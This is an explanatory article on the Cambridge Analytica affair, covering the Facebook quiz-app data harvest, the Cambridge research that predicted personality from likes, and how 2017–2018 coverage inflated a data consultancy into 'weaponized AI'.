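# How Cambridge Analytica and Similar Scandals Shaped Beliefs About What AI Can Do

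## What happened at Cambridge Analytica, and the terms needed to judge it

Cambridge Analytica was an Anglo-American political consultancy that worked on US election campaigns from 2014 to 2016. It shut down in May 2018, weeks after newspapers and a British television channel reported that it had bought personal data about tens of millions of Facebook users, nearly all of whom had never agreed to share it. Its executives had told clients that they could infer voters' personalities from data and tailor messages to them, and they took credit for Donald Trump's victory in the 2016 presidential election. People have often cited the affair since then as an example of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do to people's minds, although nobody has shown that the firm's personality profiles changed any votes.

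### The firm and its missing data

Cambridge Analytica grew out of SCL Group, formerly Strategic Communication Laboratories, a British contractor that sold behavioural research and persuasion campaigns to governments, armed forces and politicians. Nigel Oakes founded SCL, and Alexander Nix ran its elections division. According to the researcher Emma Briant (*Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma Briant* to the UK Parliament), Oakes thought the new data techniques were powerful but still in their infancy, and he was a little dismissive of what Nix's side was selling.

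In 2013 Nix recruited Christopher Wylie, a 24-year-old Canadian political operative who wanted to use psychological traits to influence how people vote. Nix then met Steve Bannon, who ran the right-wing news site Breitbart, and Robert Mercer, a hedge fund billionaire and Republican donor. The following account comes mostly from a New York Times investigation that The New Daily reprinted as *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018). Mercer helped pay for a $1.5 million trial of personality-based messaging in the 2013 race for governor of Virginia. The candidate lost, but Mercer still put $15 million into a joint venture with SCL, and Bannon named the venture Cambridge Analytica. The American company was close to a shell, because SCL's staff in London serviced its contracts and Nix headed both companies.

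The investors had paid for a tool that could identify personalities, but the firm did not have the data to make one. Campaign consultants normally worked from voting records and purchase histories, which cannot show whether a particular voter is a neurotic introvert or a religious extrovert. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre had found that the pages people "liked" on Facebook gave clues to such traits. The Centre declined to work with the firm, but Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the same university, agreed to.

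### The quiz app

Kogan's advantage was that he already had an app on Facebook. Facebook let apps collect data about their users and also about those users' friends, even friends who had never used the app. In April 2014 the company announced an end to this, but it gave existing apps another year, while new apps faced the limit at once.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, described what happened next in its complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Kogan incorporated Global Science Research (GSR) on 29 May 2014. On 4 June GSR signed a contract with SCL Elections to harvest Facebook profiles in 11 US states, score each person's personality, match the profiles to voter records that SCL supplied, and send the matched records back. A second agreement in January 2015 covered the other 39 states.

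The survey company Qualtrics recruited people to answer the questions for a few dollars each. Partway through, the app asked for access to their Facebook data, and about half refused. The organisers then added the promise "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app went on to collect each user's Facebook ID, which leads to a named profile. It also collected the names, birthdates, locations and likes of users' friends.

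Kogan now had both answers and likes for the people who took the survey. He used these pairs to train an algorithm that estimated personality from likes alone, then ran it on their friends, for whom he had only likes. He generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score. Matching these people to registered American voters by name, birthdate and location gave SCL a list of voters with their predicted traits.

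The reported figures differ because they count different things. The FTC put the number of American app users at 250,000 to 270,000. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2020), gave about 300,000 users worldwide. Wylie said Kogan handed over more than 50 million raw profiles. The largest figure, 87 million, is Facebook's upper estimate. Fortune (2018) explained that Facebook counted all the different people who were friends with the app's users when they gave permission. Facebook admitted in the same announcement, which TechRadar covered in *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*, that it did not know exactly how many people the sharing had affected. Cambridge Analytica answered that it had licensed data on 30 million people. That figure is the most useful for judging what the firm could do with voters,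 because it is roughly the number of people GSR could match to a voter record.

### The campaigns

Cambridge Analytica worked on the 2014 midterm elections for clients that included the future senator Thom Tillis and John Bolton's political action committee. In the 2016 Republican primaries, it worked for Ted Cruz and Ben Carson. It joined the Trump campaign only after Trump had beaten both.

Former campaign officials told the Times that the firm designed audiences for Trump's online advertisements and fundraising appeals, modelled turnout, bought $5 million of television advertising and advised on where he should travel. Campaigns routinely buy such help. Personality profiling, the firm's best-known technique, may hardly have featured in the campaign that made it famous. The evidence is unclear largely because Nix gave different answers to different audiences. In February 2018 he told the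 House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the firm had used personality profiling for Cruz but had no time to build it into the Trump campaign, which it joined about five and a half months before polling day (*Oral evidence*, 2018). Two months earlier he had told the BBC that the Trump work drew on "legacy psychographics" left over from Cruz. At other times he said that the profiles had helped shape Trump's strategy, but other campaign officials disputed this.

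Many people also believe that Cambridge Analytica swung the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The ICO found that the firm had made some initial enquiries about referendum work but went no further, and that the data Kogan passed on could not have played a part because it concerned American voters.

### March 2018 and the collapse

The harvesting was already public when the scandal broke, though few people had noticed. Harry Davies of The Guardian had reported it in December 2015, and the Commons committee's final report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, credits him with the first disclosure. Facebook demanded that Kogan and the firm delete the data, and both certified that they had.

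Carole Cadwalladr of The Observer, The Guardian's Sunday sister paper, began writing about the firm in early 2017 and spent a year persuading Wylie to speak on the record, according to *The Investigator* (2019), a Columbia Journalism Review profile of her. The Observer then shared the story with the New York Times and the British broadcaster Channel 4 to reach a wider audience. Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica, SCL, Wylie and Kogan on Friday 16 March 2018, the day before the articles appeared. Morris (2018), in *Cambridge Analytica suspended from Facebook*, interpreted the suspension as an attempt to act before the newspapers published.

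On 19 March Channel 4 broadcast film of Nix offering an undercover reporter services quite different from data science. In Channel 4 News' *Revealed* (2018), Nix talks about offering bribes on camera and sending "some girls" to a rival candidate's house. The firm denied using entrapment or bribes. In a second film, executives said their work had given Trump his margin of 40,000 votes across three states, a claim WHYY reported in *In hidden-camera exposé, Cambridge Analytica executives boast of role in Trump win*. The board had suspended Nix by the time the second film aired.

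Clients were already scarce, and in May the company filed for bankruptcy. In June Nix admitted to the committee that the firm had received data from GSR (Research Live, 2018), which contradicted his testimony in February.

### Three claims

Coverage of the affair conflated three claims: that the firm took data improperly, that it used the data to profile voters, and that the profiling changed votes. Each could be true while the next was false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

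The evidence that Cambridge Analytica deceived people is strong. The FTC's commissioners found unanimously in December 2019 that it had deceived Facebook users (summarised in LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users*, 2019). Facebook's own system gave apps the friends' data, so nobody had to break in. The wrong lay in making a false promise to the people taking the survey and in passing off a commercial project as academic research. This would have been deception even if every score had been random noise.

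The second claim is also well supported, with one gap. Kogan's algorithm is an example of a **predictive model**, a program that finds patterns in cases where the answer is known and uses them to guess the answer in new cases. Its guesses can beat chance across a million people and still be badly wrong about a particular person. The firm used such guesses for **psychographics**, which means sorting people by personality or values rather than age, sex or place. It measured personality with the Big Five, the standard model in personality psychology, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Contracts and emails show that the firm ordered these scores, and Channel 4's reporters recount in *Data, Democracy and Dirty Tricks* that they saw a file with a psychological profile for each of 136,000 people in Colorado. The gap is that the ICO, which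 had the firm's servers, could not determine whether any particular campaign used any particular piece of GSR's data.

The firm calculated scores, which is a fact about the firm. The third claim covers the questions about the technology, namely whether the scores were accurate and whether acting on them influenced anyone.

The firm's selling point was **microtargeting**, which means showing different political messages to small groups chosen from data about them. In an interview that WLRN published as *Cambridge Analytica 'Harvested Private Information'* (2018), Matthew Rosenberg, one of the Times reporters, gave the example of frightening neurotic voters with talk of crime and trying a more hopeful message on open-minded ones. For this to change an election, the scores have to be accurate enough to sort people correctly, the messages have to suit the people who see them, and those people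 have to change their vote or vote when they would have stayed home.

The measure for that last step is the **persuasion effect**, the average change in opinion or vote that a message causes, compared with a control group that did not see it. Suppose a campaign picks 10,000 voters and shows an advertisement to a random half. If 42% of the people who saw it then support the candidate, compared with 41% of the rest, the persuasion effect is one percentage point. Testing personality profiling requires a second experiment, in which one random group sees an advertisement matched to their personality scores and another sees the campaign's best general advertisement. If support is 42% in both groups, the profiling added nothing to the advertising's effect.

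An election result offers no such comparison, because we can't observe the same election with Trump running without Cambridge Analytica. The executives boasted about 40,000 votes, but a margin that thin shows only that a small effect would have been enough to decide the result, not that the firm had one. The same argument could credit the victory to Trump's travel schedule or a week of bad headlines for his opponent.

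The day after his story appeared, Rosenberg was asked whether the firm had really changed people's minds. He replied, "I don't think we have the evidence to back that up". A month later, Kogan told MPs that his scores were "highly inaccurate" and made little sense for political advertising, as the Guernsey Press reported in *Facebook data in Cambridge Analytica row ‘highly inaccurate’, says academic* (2018). Kogan had reasons to play down what he had sold, just as Nix had reasons to play up the firm's abilities to clients and play them down to Parliament. Wylie was describing a tool he had helped to build. Their statements cannot settle the third claim either way, but the ICO later judged that the firm had used familiar methods and widely available software.

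The third claim spread with the other two partly because of **framing**, the way coverage selects and stresses parts of a story and so suggests what the problem is. The Times investigation called the firm's product "a potentially powerful new weapon" and put its account of the firm's origins under the heading "Reading voters' minds". Further down, it reported that campaign officials disputed Nix's account of what the profiles had done. A reader could finish the article with all the facts and still think of the product mainly as a weapon.

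That reader would have formed a **capability belief**, a belief about what an AI system can do. An example is "They can predict what I'll do better than my friends can", which is close to Wylie's claim to Channel 4 that an algorithm fed with likes could reach "better than human level accuracy at predicting your behavior". Beliefs about whether a system's use is right or lawful, such as "They had no right to my data", are not capability beliefs.

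To most people in 2016, "AI" meant the voice assistant on a phone, the robots in films, or the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go that March. Hardly anyone had used a system that could write an argument or hold a conversation, so people pictured an AI that influenced voters as a hidden algorithm that tracked them, scored them and chose what they saw.

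## 2012 to 2016: predicting personality from Facebook likes, and selling the prediction

Before Cambridge Analytica began looking for customers, American reporters had told the public that Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign had insight into individual voters. Most of the coverage was admiring.

### The Obama precedent

TIME published *Inside the Secret World of the Data Crunchers Who Helped Obama Win* the day after the 2012 election. It opened with the discovery that West Coast women in their forties were the group most likely to give money for a chance to dine with George Clooney and Obama. Aides looked for an East Coast celebrity with the same appeal, chose Sarah Jessica Parker, and ran another dinner contest. The technique was familiar in mail-order retail, and the campaign's "chief scientist", Rayid Ghani, had worked on supermarket promotions. But the campaign kept the details secret,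 and when reporters asked about the analysts' work, its spokesman answered, "They are our nuclear codes".

Other accounts made larger claims. In MIT Technology Review's *How Obama’s Team Used Big Data to Rally Voters* (2012), the journalist Sasha Issenberg wrote that the campaign knew how to "turn you into the type of person it wanted you to be". The Week's *How geeks re-elected the president* said the campaign may have known readers' votes before they did, and that this was no hyperbole. These claims credit the campaign with two separate abilities: predicting what a voter will do and changing it.

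Issenberg's reporting showed how different the two were. In 2008, Obama's callers held 5,000 to 10,000 short interviews a week in each battleground state, asking people whom they supported. Software then looked for patterns linking the answers to as many as 1,000 facts the campaign held on each voter, drawn from registration records, consumer data companies and earlier contacts. Each voter got two scores, one for the chance of voting and one for the chance of supporting Obama. Ethan Roeder, who worked on the 2012 data team, called such a model "essentially an opinion poll" extended to individuals (Roeder (2012), in *The role of Data on the Obama Re‐Elect*).

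Scores like these can forecast elections well. Dan Wagner, later the campaign's chief analyst, used them to predict congressional races in the 2010 midterms and missed by an average of 2.5 percent. But a forecast of the total can be good even if the campaign knows little about each person, because individual errors largely cancel out. If 1,000 voters each have a 60% chance of supporting a candidate, the campaign can expect about 600 votes without knowing which voters will cast them.

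Persuasion was harder to predict, because a middling score could mean either that a voter was torn between the parties or that the campaign knew nothing about that person. Chris Wyant, who ran the 2012 general election effort in Ohio, admitted to Issenberg that "we were guessing about persuasion". So the campaign ran experiments, mailing different arguments to randomly chosen voters and telephoning them afterwards to see whose views had shifted. Arguments about equal pay and women's health worked best on voters whose scores gave them only a 20% or 40% chance of backing Obama, people a traditional campaign would have ignored. In February 2012 volunteers also attempted 500,000 persuasive conversations, and analysts used follow-up polls to score voters from 0 to 10 on how likely one such conversation was to shift them.

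That December, Roeder said some of the awed accounts were as "detached from reality" as the conspiracy theories, and that Obama had won because he was the better candidate. He pointed to the 4,000 paid staff and more than 800 field offices that used the voter lists. He blamed the public's misunderstanding partly on the campaign's own secrecy. Its leaders had balked at calling a training course the "Data Academy" because the word "data" was frightening, so it became the "Field Tech Academy". The secrecy led to rumours, including one that the campaign tracked which voters watched pornography.

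Roeder had reason to credit the candidate, but the political scientist Eitan Hersh, who had no campaign to defend, reached a similarly modest view of the data after examining campaign databases and surveying thousands of the people who used them. In *Hacking the Electorate*, Hersh (2015) found that campaigns relied mostly on public records, above all voter registration files. Commercial data, such as purchase records, predicted comparatively little of political interest. The Obama campaign could find young supporters in rural Ohio because the registration file gave each voter's age. Support for gay marriage also went with support for Obama, but no record listed which voters held that view, and nothing in the campaign's data predicted it well. Hersh used the term "perceived voters" for voters as they appear in a campaign's spreadsheet, as distinct from the actual people.

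In *Hacking the Electorate*, Hersh called the belief that campaigns hold accurate, detailed information on voters' preferences the "information fallacy". Pack, in a British review of the book, thought the point held for British parties too.

Hersh's findings suggested that purchase records and registration files could not show what sort of person a voter was. Anyone with a source that did would have something valuable to sell, and two papers from Cambridge seemed to describe one.

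### From likes to personality scores

The first was *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). David Stillwell owned a Facebook app called myPersonality, which gave people a personality test and asked to use their results and profiles for research. The study used data from 58,466 American volunteers from the app. Most had answered 20 questions measuring the Big Five traits.

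The researchers began with a table that had a row for each volunteer and a column for each thing a person could like on Facebook. A cell held 1 if the volunteer liked that thing and 0 if not. The volunteers had liked more than 9 million different things, but most of these had only one or a few fans, so the researchers dropped anything with fewer than 20. That left 55,814 columns and about 10 million cells containing a 1, so about 99.7% of the cells were zeros.

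A table this wide and empty is hard to learn from, so the researchers shrank it with singular-value decomposition, a standard method for finding columns that tend to go together. People who like Minecraft, for example, may also tend to like anime and fan fiction. The method can replace many such columns with one number for how strongly a person fits the pattern. They kept the 100 strongest patterns, so each volunteer became a list of 100 numbers. These captured only 28% of the variation in the original table, but that was enough for the predictions. Adding the third pattern alone raised the accuracy of the openness predictions from a correlation of 0.1 to 0.4.

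The last step was linear regression, which estimates how much weight to give each number:

predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here C₁ to C₁₀₀ are a person's 100 numbers, and the computer chooses α and the β weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the known test scores. The researchers split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine and predicted the scores of the tenth, then repeated this for each group, so they never tested the model on the same people they had used to fit it. Kogan's app relied on the same basic idea.

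The researchers measured accuracy for personality by the correlation (r) between predicted and actual scores, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The correlation was highest for openness, at 0.43, followed by extraversion at 0.40, and was about 0.3 for the other three traits. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a later review, explains that at r = 0.40, likes and test scores share 16% of their variance, leaving 84% unexplained.

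The paper's more striking results concerned other attributes. Given one random person from each group, the model could tell African Americans from white Americans 95% of the time, gay men from heterosexual men 88% of the time, and Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time. The last figure means that the model gave the Democrat in a random pair the higher Democratic score 85% of the time, not that it identified the party of 85% of all voters. Kosinski and colleagues also cautioned that people who state their politics on their profile may like different things from those who don't, which could make the model seem more accurate than it is.

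Some of the predictive likes were puzzling, which probably helped make the paper famous. Liking "Curly Fries" or "Thunderstorms" went with high intelligence, though the researchers could see no obvious connection. The regression had found that people in the sample who liked these pages scored higher on average on a 20-item intelligence test, but to a reader the result can look like a machine seeing into the mind.

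### "Better than your friends"

The claim that a computer knows you better than your friends do comes from the second paper, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). It used data from 86,220 myPersonality volunteers who had answered a 100-item questionnaire. For 17,622 of them, at least one invited friend or relative had also described them on a 10-item version. The computer's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings.

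"Knowing you" here meant matching how you describe yourself on a questionnaire. This is a reasonable test, since psychologists measure personality this way, but it somewhat favours the computer. The program had learned from thousands of completed questionnaires how likes relate to answers, while a friend filled in ten items once, with no practice or feedback. A friend may also know many things that a Big Five score doesn't include, such as whom you owe money to or what you would do if your brother asked for help.

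Youyou and colleagues did have surprising evidence that went beyond self-description. The computer's scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' scores did, and predicted some outcomes better than the volunteers' own test scores.

Accuracy depended on how many likes the computer had. According to the University of Cambridge's press release, *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The university claimed that, since the average user had about 227 likes, this kind of AI had the potential to "know us better than our closest companions". By its own figures, however, the average user had 73 too few likes for the computer to beat a spouse. Kogan's scores usually required at least ten likes, which by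 the same figures was enough to beat a colleague but not a friend.

The release used the term "artificial intelligence" and quoted Wu Youyou comparing the prospects with *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with his operating system. At Stanford, where Michal Kosinski had moved, Parker (2015) wrote that artificial intelligence could draw inferences about a person as accurately as a spouse could. Science News told readers that a program might understand them better than their colleagues, relatives or spouse did. The likes-based model of 2013 was a weighted sum, and the 2015 model was similar. Few readers would have pictured a weighted sum when they read "artificial intelligence", though the term was defensible because researchers count such methods as machine learning.

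### How accurate is a correlation of 0.4?

A correlation is easier to picture as the share of people a prediction classifies correctly. Suppose a campaign wants to split voters into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half, and send each half a different message. How often would a prediction put a voter in the correct half?

Assume that predicted and true scores both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and correlate at r. A voter lands in the correct half if both scores are above average or both are below. MathWorld's *Bivariate Normal Distribution* gives the chance that both are above as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, and the chance that both are below is the same. Adding them gives:

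chance of the correct half = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The chance of putting a voter in the correct half is 50% at r = 0, the same as tossing a coin, and 100% at r = 1. At r = 0.4, arcsin(0.4) is about 0.41. Dividing by π gives 0.13, and adding 0.5 gives a chance of about 63%. Out of 1,000 voters, the campaign would put about 630 in the correct half, compared with about 500 by tossing a coin.

The table shows the formula applied to the 2013 figures, alongside a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by Azucar and colleagues, as reported in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

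| Trait | Correlation in the 2013 study | Correlation in the meta-analysis | Correct half, from the 2013 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.39 | 64% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Conscientiousness | about 0.3 | 0.35 | about 60% |
| Agreeableness | about 0.3 | 0.29 | about 60% |
| Neuroticism | about 0.3 | 0.33 | about 60% |

The 2015 result looks less dramatic in these terms. With a correlation of 0.56, the computer places 69% of people in the correct half, while friends, at 0.49, place 66%.

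Campaigns might prefer to pick out the extremes, but that is even harder. If a campaign takes the tenth of voters with the highest predicted scores on a trait, again with r = 0.4, only about 27% of them really belong to the top tenth under the same assumptions. That is far better than the 10% in a random list, but more than a fifth of the voters chosen would be below average on the trait.

These figures slightly understate the method's accuracy, because the test it is compared with is itself unreliable. When people took the 20-item test twice, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that likes were roughly as informative about openness as the test, but that result reflects the short test's low reliability as much as how informative likes are. The textbook correction divides 0.43 by the square root of 0.50, giving an estimated correlation of 0.61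 with a person's underlying openness. That would put 71% of voters in the correct half.

An advertiser can make money from odds like these, because being right slightly more often is profitable with a large audience. But it is misleading to describe them as knowledge of each voter.

### The pitch

Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, gave his best-known talk, *The Power of Big Data and Psychographics*, at the Concordia Summit in New York in September 2016. He told the audience that hundreds of thousands of Americans had filled in the firm's personality survey, and that the firm had used their answers to build a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. He said it held "four or five thousand data points" on each of them. The firm's website offered political clients up to 5,000 data points on more than 230 million Americans.

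The number of data points about a voter is a poor guide to how much anyone knows about them. Obama's analysts had up to 1,000 per voter in 2008 and still had to guess about persuasion. In the 2013 study, accuracy rose steeply with the first few patterns and then levelled off, and each additional like added less. A five-thousandth fact about a voter, perhaps a magazine subscription, mostly repeats what the others imply.

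"Every adult" was a stretch as well. The accuracy in the Cambridge papers depended on having a person's likes, and Kogan's company had matched some 30 million profiles to voters, or about one in eight of the people on the website's count. For the rest, the firm would have had to work from consumer and voter records, the sources that Hersh had found so limited. (Investigators later examined the marketing claims in detail.)

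Nix then took gun rights as an example to show how the profiles would be used. For highly neurotic and conscientious voters, he showed an advertisement with an intruder's hand coming through a broken window, and presented a gun as insurance. For agreeable people who were closed to new experience, and so cared about tradition and family, he showed a man and a child hunting at sunset. He credited such methods with helping Ted Cruz rise from obscurity to second place in the Republican primaries. He finished by telling the audience that one of the two remaining presidential candidates was using these technologies, a claim that was hard to reconcile with his later testimony to MPs.

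Cambridge Analytica made clients much the same offer. The New York Times found in 2018 that its contract with John Bolton's political action committee described the service as "behavioral microtargeting with psychographic messaging". The phrase implies that a company able to predict people's personalities can also influence them.

The Cambridge papers support only the claim that Facebook likes can predict personality. Kosinski and colleagues did suggest, in their closing paragraphs, that advertisers could use personality scores. For example, an insurance ad could emphasise security to neurotic people and threats to emotionally stable ones. Nix did the opposite and aimed his burglar ad at neurotic people. Both approaches sound plausible, so knowing that a voter is neurotic does not tell a campaign which message will work. Somebody has to test them.

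Even with the right messages, sorting errors greatly reduce the gain. Suppose a campaign has two advertisements, one for people in the upper half of a trait and one for those in the lower half. Compared with the campaign's best general advertisement, each wins one percentage point more support among the people it suits and loses one point among the others. With perfect sorting, the campaign gains a full point. With r = 0.4, it gains a point among 63% of its audience and loses one among 37%, for a net gain of about a quarter of a point, or 26 votes for every 10,000 people reached. For neuroticism, at r = 0.3, the net gain is about a fifth of a point.

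The one-point effect is a made-up figure used for the arithmetic. Neither Cambridge paper measured the effect of any advertisement, and the best-known experiments with personality-matched advertising on Facebook came out only in 2017. Obama's analysts had not needed a theory of personality, because they sent the competing messages to randomly chosen voters and counted how many changed their minds.

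## December 2016 to 2018: how a data firm came to be described as an AI weapon

Before Trump won, Alexander Nix's sales talk had reached only a conference hall in New York and some viewers on YouTube. His claims reached a mass readership after the election, mostly through journalists who found them alarming. The first big article was about "big data", but three months later writers were calling the firm's product "weaponized AI".

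### A bomb made of big data

In December 2016 the Swiss magazine Das Magazin ran an article by Hannes Grassegger and Mikael Krogerus under a German title meaning "I only showed that the bomb exists", a quote from Michal Kosinski, the psychologist behind the papers on Facebook likes. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published an English version in January as *The Data That Turned the World Upside Down*, and a Greek research institute published a version in February as *Big Data and the Future of Democracy*. *Big Data and the Future of Democracy* (Grassegger and Krogerus, 2017) never uses the term "artificial intelligence" and calls Cambridge Analytica a "Big Data company".

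They still credited the firm with a great deal. They wrote that Trump's team tested 175,000 variations of its advertisements on the day of the third presidential debate, and that canvassers used an app that showed the personality type of the people in a house and rang only at doors the app rated as receptive. In their account, the firm had sorted Americans into 32 personality types, its data analysis lay behind the decision to concentrate on Michigan and Wisconsin in the last weeks, and "the candidate became the instrument for implementing a big data model."

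Much of this came from Nix, who had given the reporters an interview, and some of it was less exotic than it sounded. The 175,000 variations differed mostly in details such as headings, colours and captions, and a campaign can find out which colour gets more clicks without knowing anything about personality. The firm would not give the reporters any proof that its methods had worked. The reporters conceded that the question might be impossible to answer, but offered as clues Ted Cruz's rise in the primaries, a higher rural vote, fewer early votes from African Americans, and how little money Trump had spent. Any of these could have other causes, and the low spending is evidence of effective advertising only if one already believes that the advertising worked.

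Their one piece of experimental evidence came from Kosinski and a colleague, Sandra Matz, who had found that matching Facebook advertisements to people's personalities could attract up to 63% more clicks. Those advertisements were for products, and clicking on one is very different from voting.

Near the end, the article includes a statement that Cambridge Analytica issued after the German version appeared: "Psychographics was hardly used at all." The firm also denied using data from Facebook, which was misleading at best, since it had paid for Kogan's harvest of Facebook data. But the remark about psychographics fits what Nix later told MPs about the Trump campaign. Readers in early 2017 had both the chief executive's boasts about his product and a company statement playing it down, and the boasts made a much better story.

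So the weapon came before the AI. Kosinski had his bomb, and the authors, citing Nix, called Facebook "the ultimate weapon".

### Scout's machine

Scout, a small American online publication, brought the two ideas together in February 2017 when it ran "The Rise of the Weaponized AI Propaganda Machine" by its founders, Berit Anderson and Brett Horvath. *AI-Propaganda And The New Politics of Tech*, NYU Tisch's announcement of a talk by the pair, describes Scout as a mix of reporting and "near-term science fiction". According to the announcement, they thought Trump and his allies had combined advertising targeting, behaviour tracking, natural language processing (software that handles human language) and "adaptive engagement scripts" into "an automated political engagement machine".

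These parts are very different. Any advertiser could buy targeting and tracking from Facebook. Natural language processing is AI by most definitions, but campaign officials did not include it among the services they later described to the New York Times. Giving all the parts one name suggested that they could steer public opinion without human help, which none of them could do separately. The speakers also planned to imagine with their audience a future in which public opinion became a kind of high-frequency trading.

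Horvath's speaker profile, CXOTalk's *Brett Horvath*, presents the article as the result of a five-month investigation that began after the presidential election, but the article appeared in February 2017, only about three months after the election. The profile also places the firm within wider information warfare that included Russian botnets, which are networks of automated accounts. Because the power of the firm's system was unknown, the story could also support the opposite argument. In its preface to Grassegger and Krogerus, the Greek institute had told readers to stop blaming Russia, because "the Iron Cage we constructed ourselves".

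The change from "big data" to "AI" also changed what readers were likely to picture. Data is something a company owns and somebody has to use, whereas most people think of an AI as acting by itself.

### Two magazines pick up the phrase

Fortune columnist Dan Lyons took up the idea on 30 March in *How Companies Will Use Artificial Intelligence To Sell To You* (Lyons, 2017). He introduced it as a theory "from the fringe of the tech world" that Trump had won because of "weaponized" AI. The adjective came from Jonathan Albright, a data scientist at Elon University in North Carolina. One paragraph later, Lyons stated plainly that the Trump campaign "used an AI-powered system made by Cambridge Analytica".

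Lyons supported this with the firm's own marketing claim about how many Americans it had profiled, and in how much detail. He also quoted Albright's opinion that "it's a level of social engineering I've never seen before". Albright added that the firm was not the only one doing such things, and described a system called T, which had produced at least 80,000 computer-narrated videos on YouTube. Lyons reported no connection between T and Cambridge Analytica, but T was a real example of automated content and probably made the rest of the column more convincing.

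Lyons then applied the idea to business, arguing that the same methods had sold soap for years and that if an AI could get people off the couch to vote, "then certainly" it could persuade them to choose Samsung over Apple. The column is partly a joke. The only experimental evidence on personality targeting that Grassegger and Krogerus had reported came from product advertising, and they had stretched it to cover elections. Lyons did the reverse, treating the election, where there was no such evidence, as proof that the method would sell products.

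That April, PC Magazine's *Meet The Weaponized Propaganda AI That Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself* (2017) used almost every phrase then in circulation. It attributed "weaponized AI propaganda machine" to "some", but stated as fact that Cambridge Analytica "specializes in the mass manipulation of thought". The claim in the second half of the headline goes back to the Cambridge research of 2015.

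### One essay on four websites

In August 2017 Vyacheslav Polonski, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, published an essay about AI in elections on four websites in four days. It appeared first on the Council on Foreign Relations' site, then on The Conversation, the World Economic Forum's site and his own institute's site.

The institute's version of *Artificial intelligence can save democracy, unless it destroys it first* (Polonski, 2017) reports that Cambridge Analytica had "rolled out" a large campaign in 2016 to target voters by their individual psychology. According to the article, paranoid voters had received messages based on fear, and conservative ones had received appeals to tradition and community. These messages closely resemble the two gun-rights advertisements that Nix had shown in New York as an example of his method. Less than a year after Nix's sales talk,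 his demonstration had become an account of what voters had received. Polonski wrote that each voter would "get a different Trump", but gave no evidence of any advertisement's effect.

In the version on The Conversation, Polonski wrote that there was evidence that campaigners had used AI-powered technologies to manipulate citizens, and that "some even claim these tools were decisive in the outcome of the vote". The versions that appeared over the next two days left out both sentences, which made the text a little more cautious. One of them, published by the World Economic Forum, had a much less cautious headline, *How artificial intelligence silently took over democracy*. In the article itself, Polonski argued that the technology "is not inherently harmful" and that political bots could warn people who shared false stories.

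The headline was that AI had taken over democracy, but Polonski ended the article by suggesting that AI might improve it. Whether people read only the headline or the whole article, they would have come away thinking that AI was already a powerful force in elections, since his hopes depended on that as much as his fears did.

### Whistleblowers and killer robots

Carole Cadwalladr, whose reporting for The Observer eventually broke the scandal, preferred the language of war and crime. The headline of her best-known 2017 article called the referendum on EU membership "the great British Brexit robbery". Her March 2018 profile of Christopher Wylie was headlined "I made Steve Bannon's psychological warfare tool", and Wylie told her that the firm had built models to target Facebook users' "inner demons".

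Her evidence, which came from insiders, documents and a first-hand witness, was far better than anyone else's, but it was about people, money and data. Wylie could describe what the firm collected and what it hoped to do with it, but he could not tell her from this whether the models influenced voters. The ICO later found that the firm's involvement in the referendum had never gone beyond enquiries.

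Four days after the scandal broke, *Killer robots?* (2018), an article on the technology site The Next Web, told readers who heard "sensationalists" warn about killer robots to point them to Cambridge Analytica instead. It described "the real AI threat" as unethical people using "literal propaganda machines for planet-scale social engineering". It accused the firm of using "weaponized AI" and of assaulting democracy in the Brexit vote, the Cruz campaign and the 2016 presidential election.

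The writer cited Kosinski's research as evidence, but misdated to 2013 the comparison with human judges that Kosinski and his colleagues published in 2015. According to the article, Kogan had "almost certainly" used the method, though he denied it. The writer was also scornful about what the method could do, arguing that "better than humans" was no measure of an AI's ability, since a paper aeroplane also flies better than a human can, and that the firm had relied on "bad science".

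The article oddly mocked the software as crude while fearing it as powerful. If the science was bad, the propaganda machine may well have failed, which would make it a poor example of dangerous AI next to killer robots. Bad science can still do harm, as when a court trusts a faulty lie detector, but that harm comes from people believing in the tool. The article instead accused Cambridge Analytica of successfully manipulating entire populations.

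### The sceptics of 2017

Several writers had doubted all this from the start. In February 2017 David Karpf, who studies digital campaigning at George Washington University, compared Cambridge Analytica to Theranos, the blood-testing company whose machines did not work as advertised. He thought both companies had superb marketing and had delivered very little of what they promised. In March the Guardian columnist George Monbiot asked whether big data was being used to bypass people's reason and change their votes. He answered, "probably not. Or not yet", although his column's headline began "Big data's power is terrifying". He thought the frightening articles had been written in good faith but relied too heavily on the firm's claims, and admitted that he had believed them until he read the rebuttals.

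Patrick Durusau, responding to Scout on his blog, also objected that campaigns had been using the techniques attributed to Cambridge Analytica since John F. Kennedy's in 1960. He added that if people were as easy to sway as Anderson and Horvath supposed, there should be no political diversity left.

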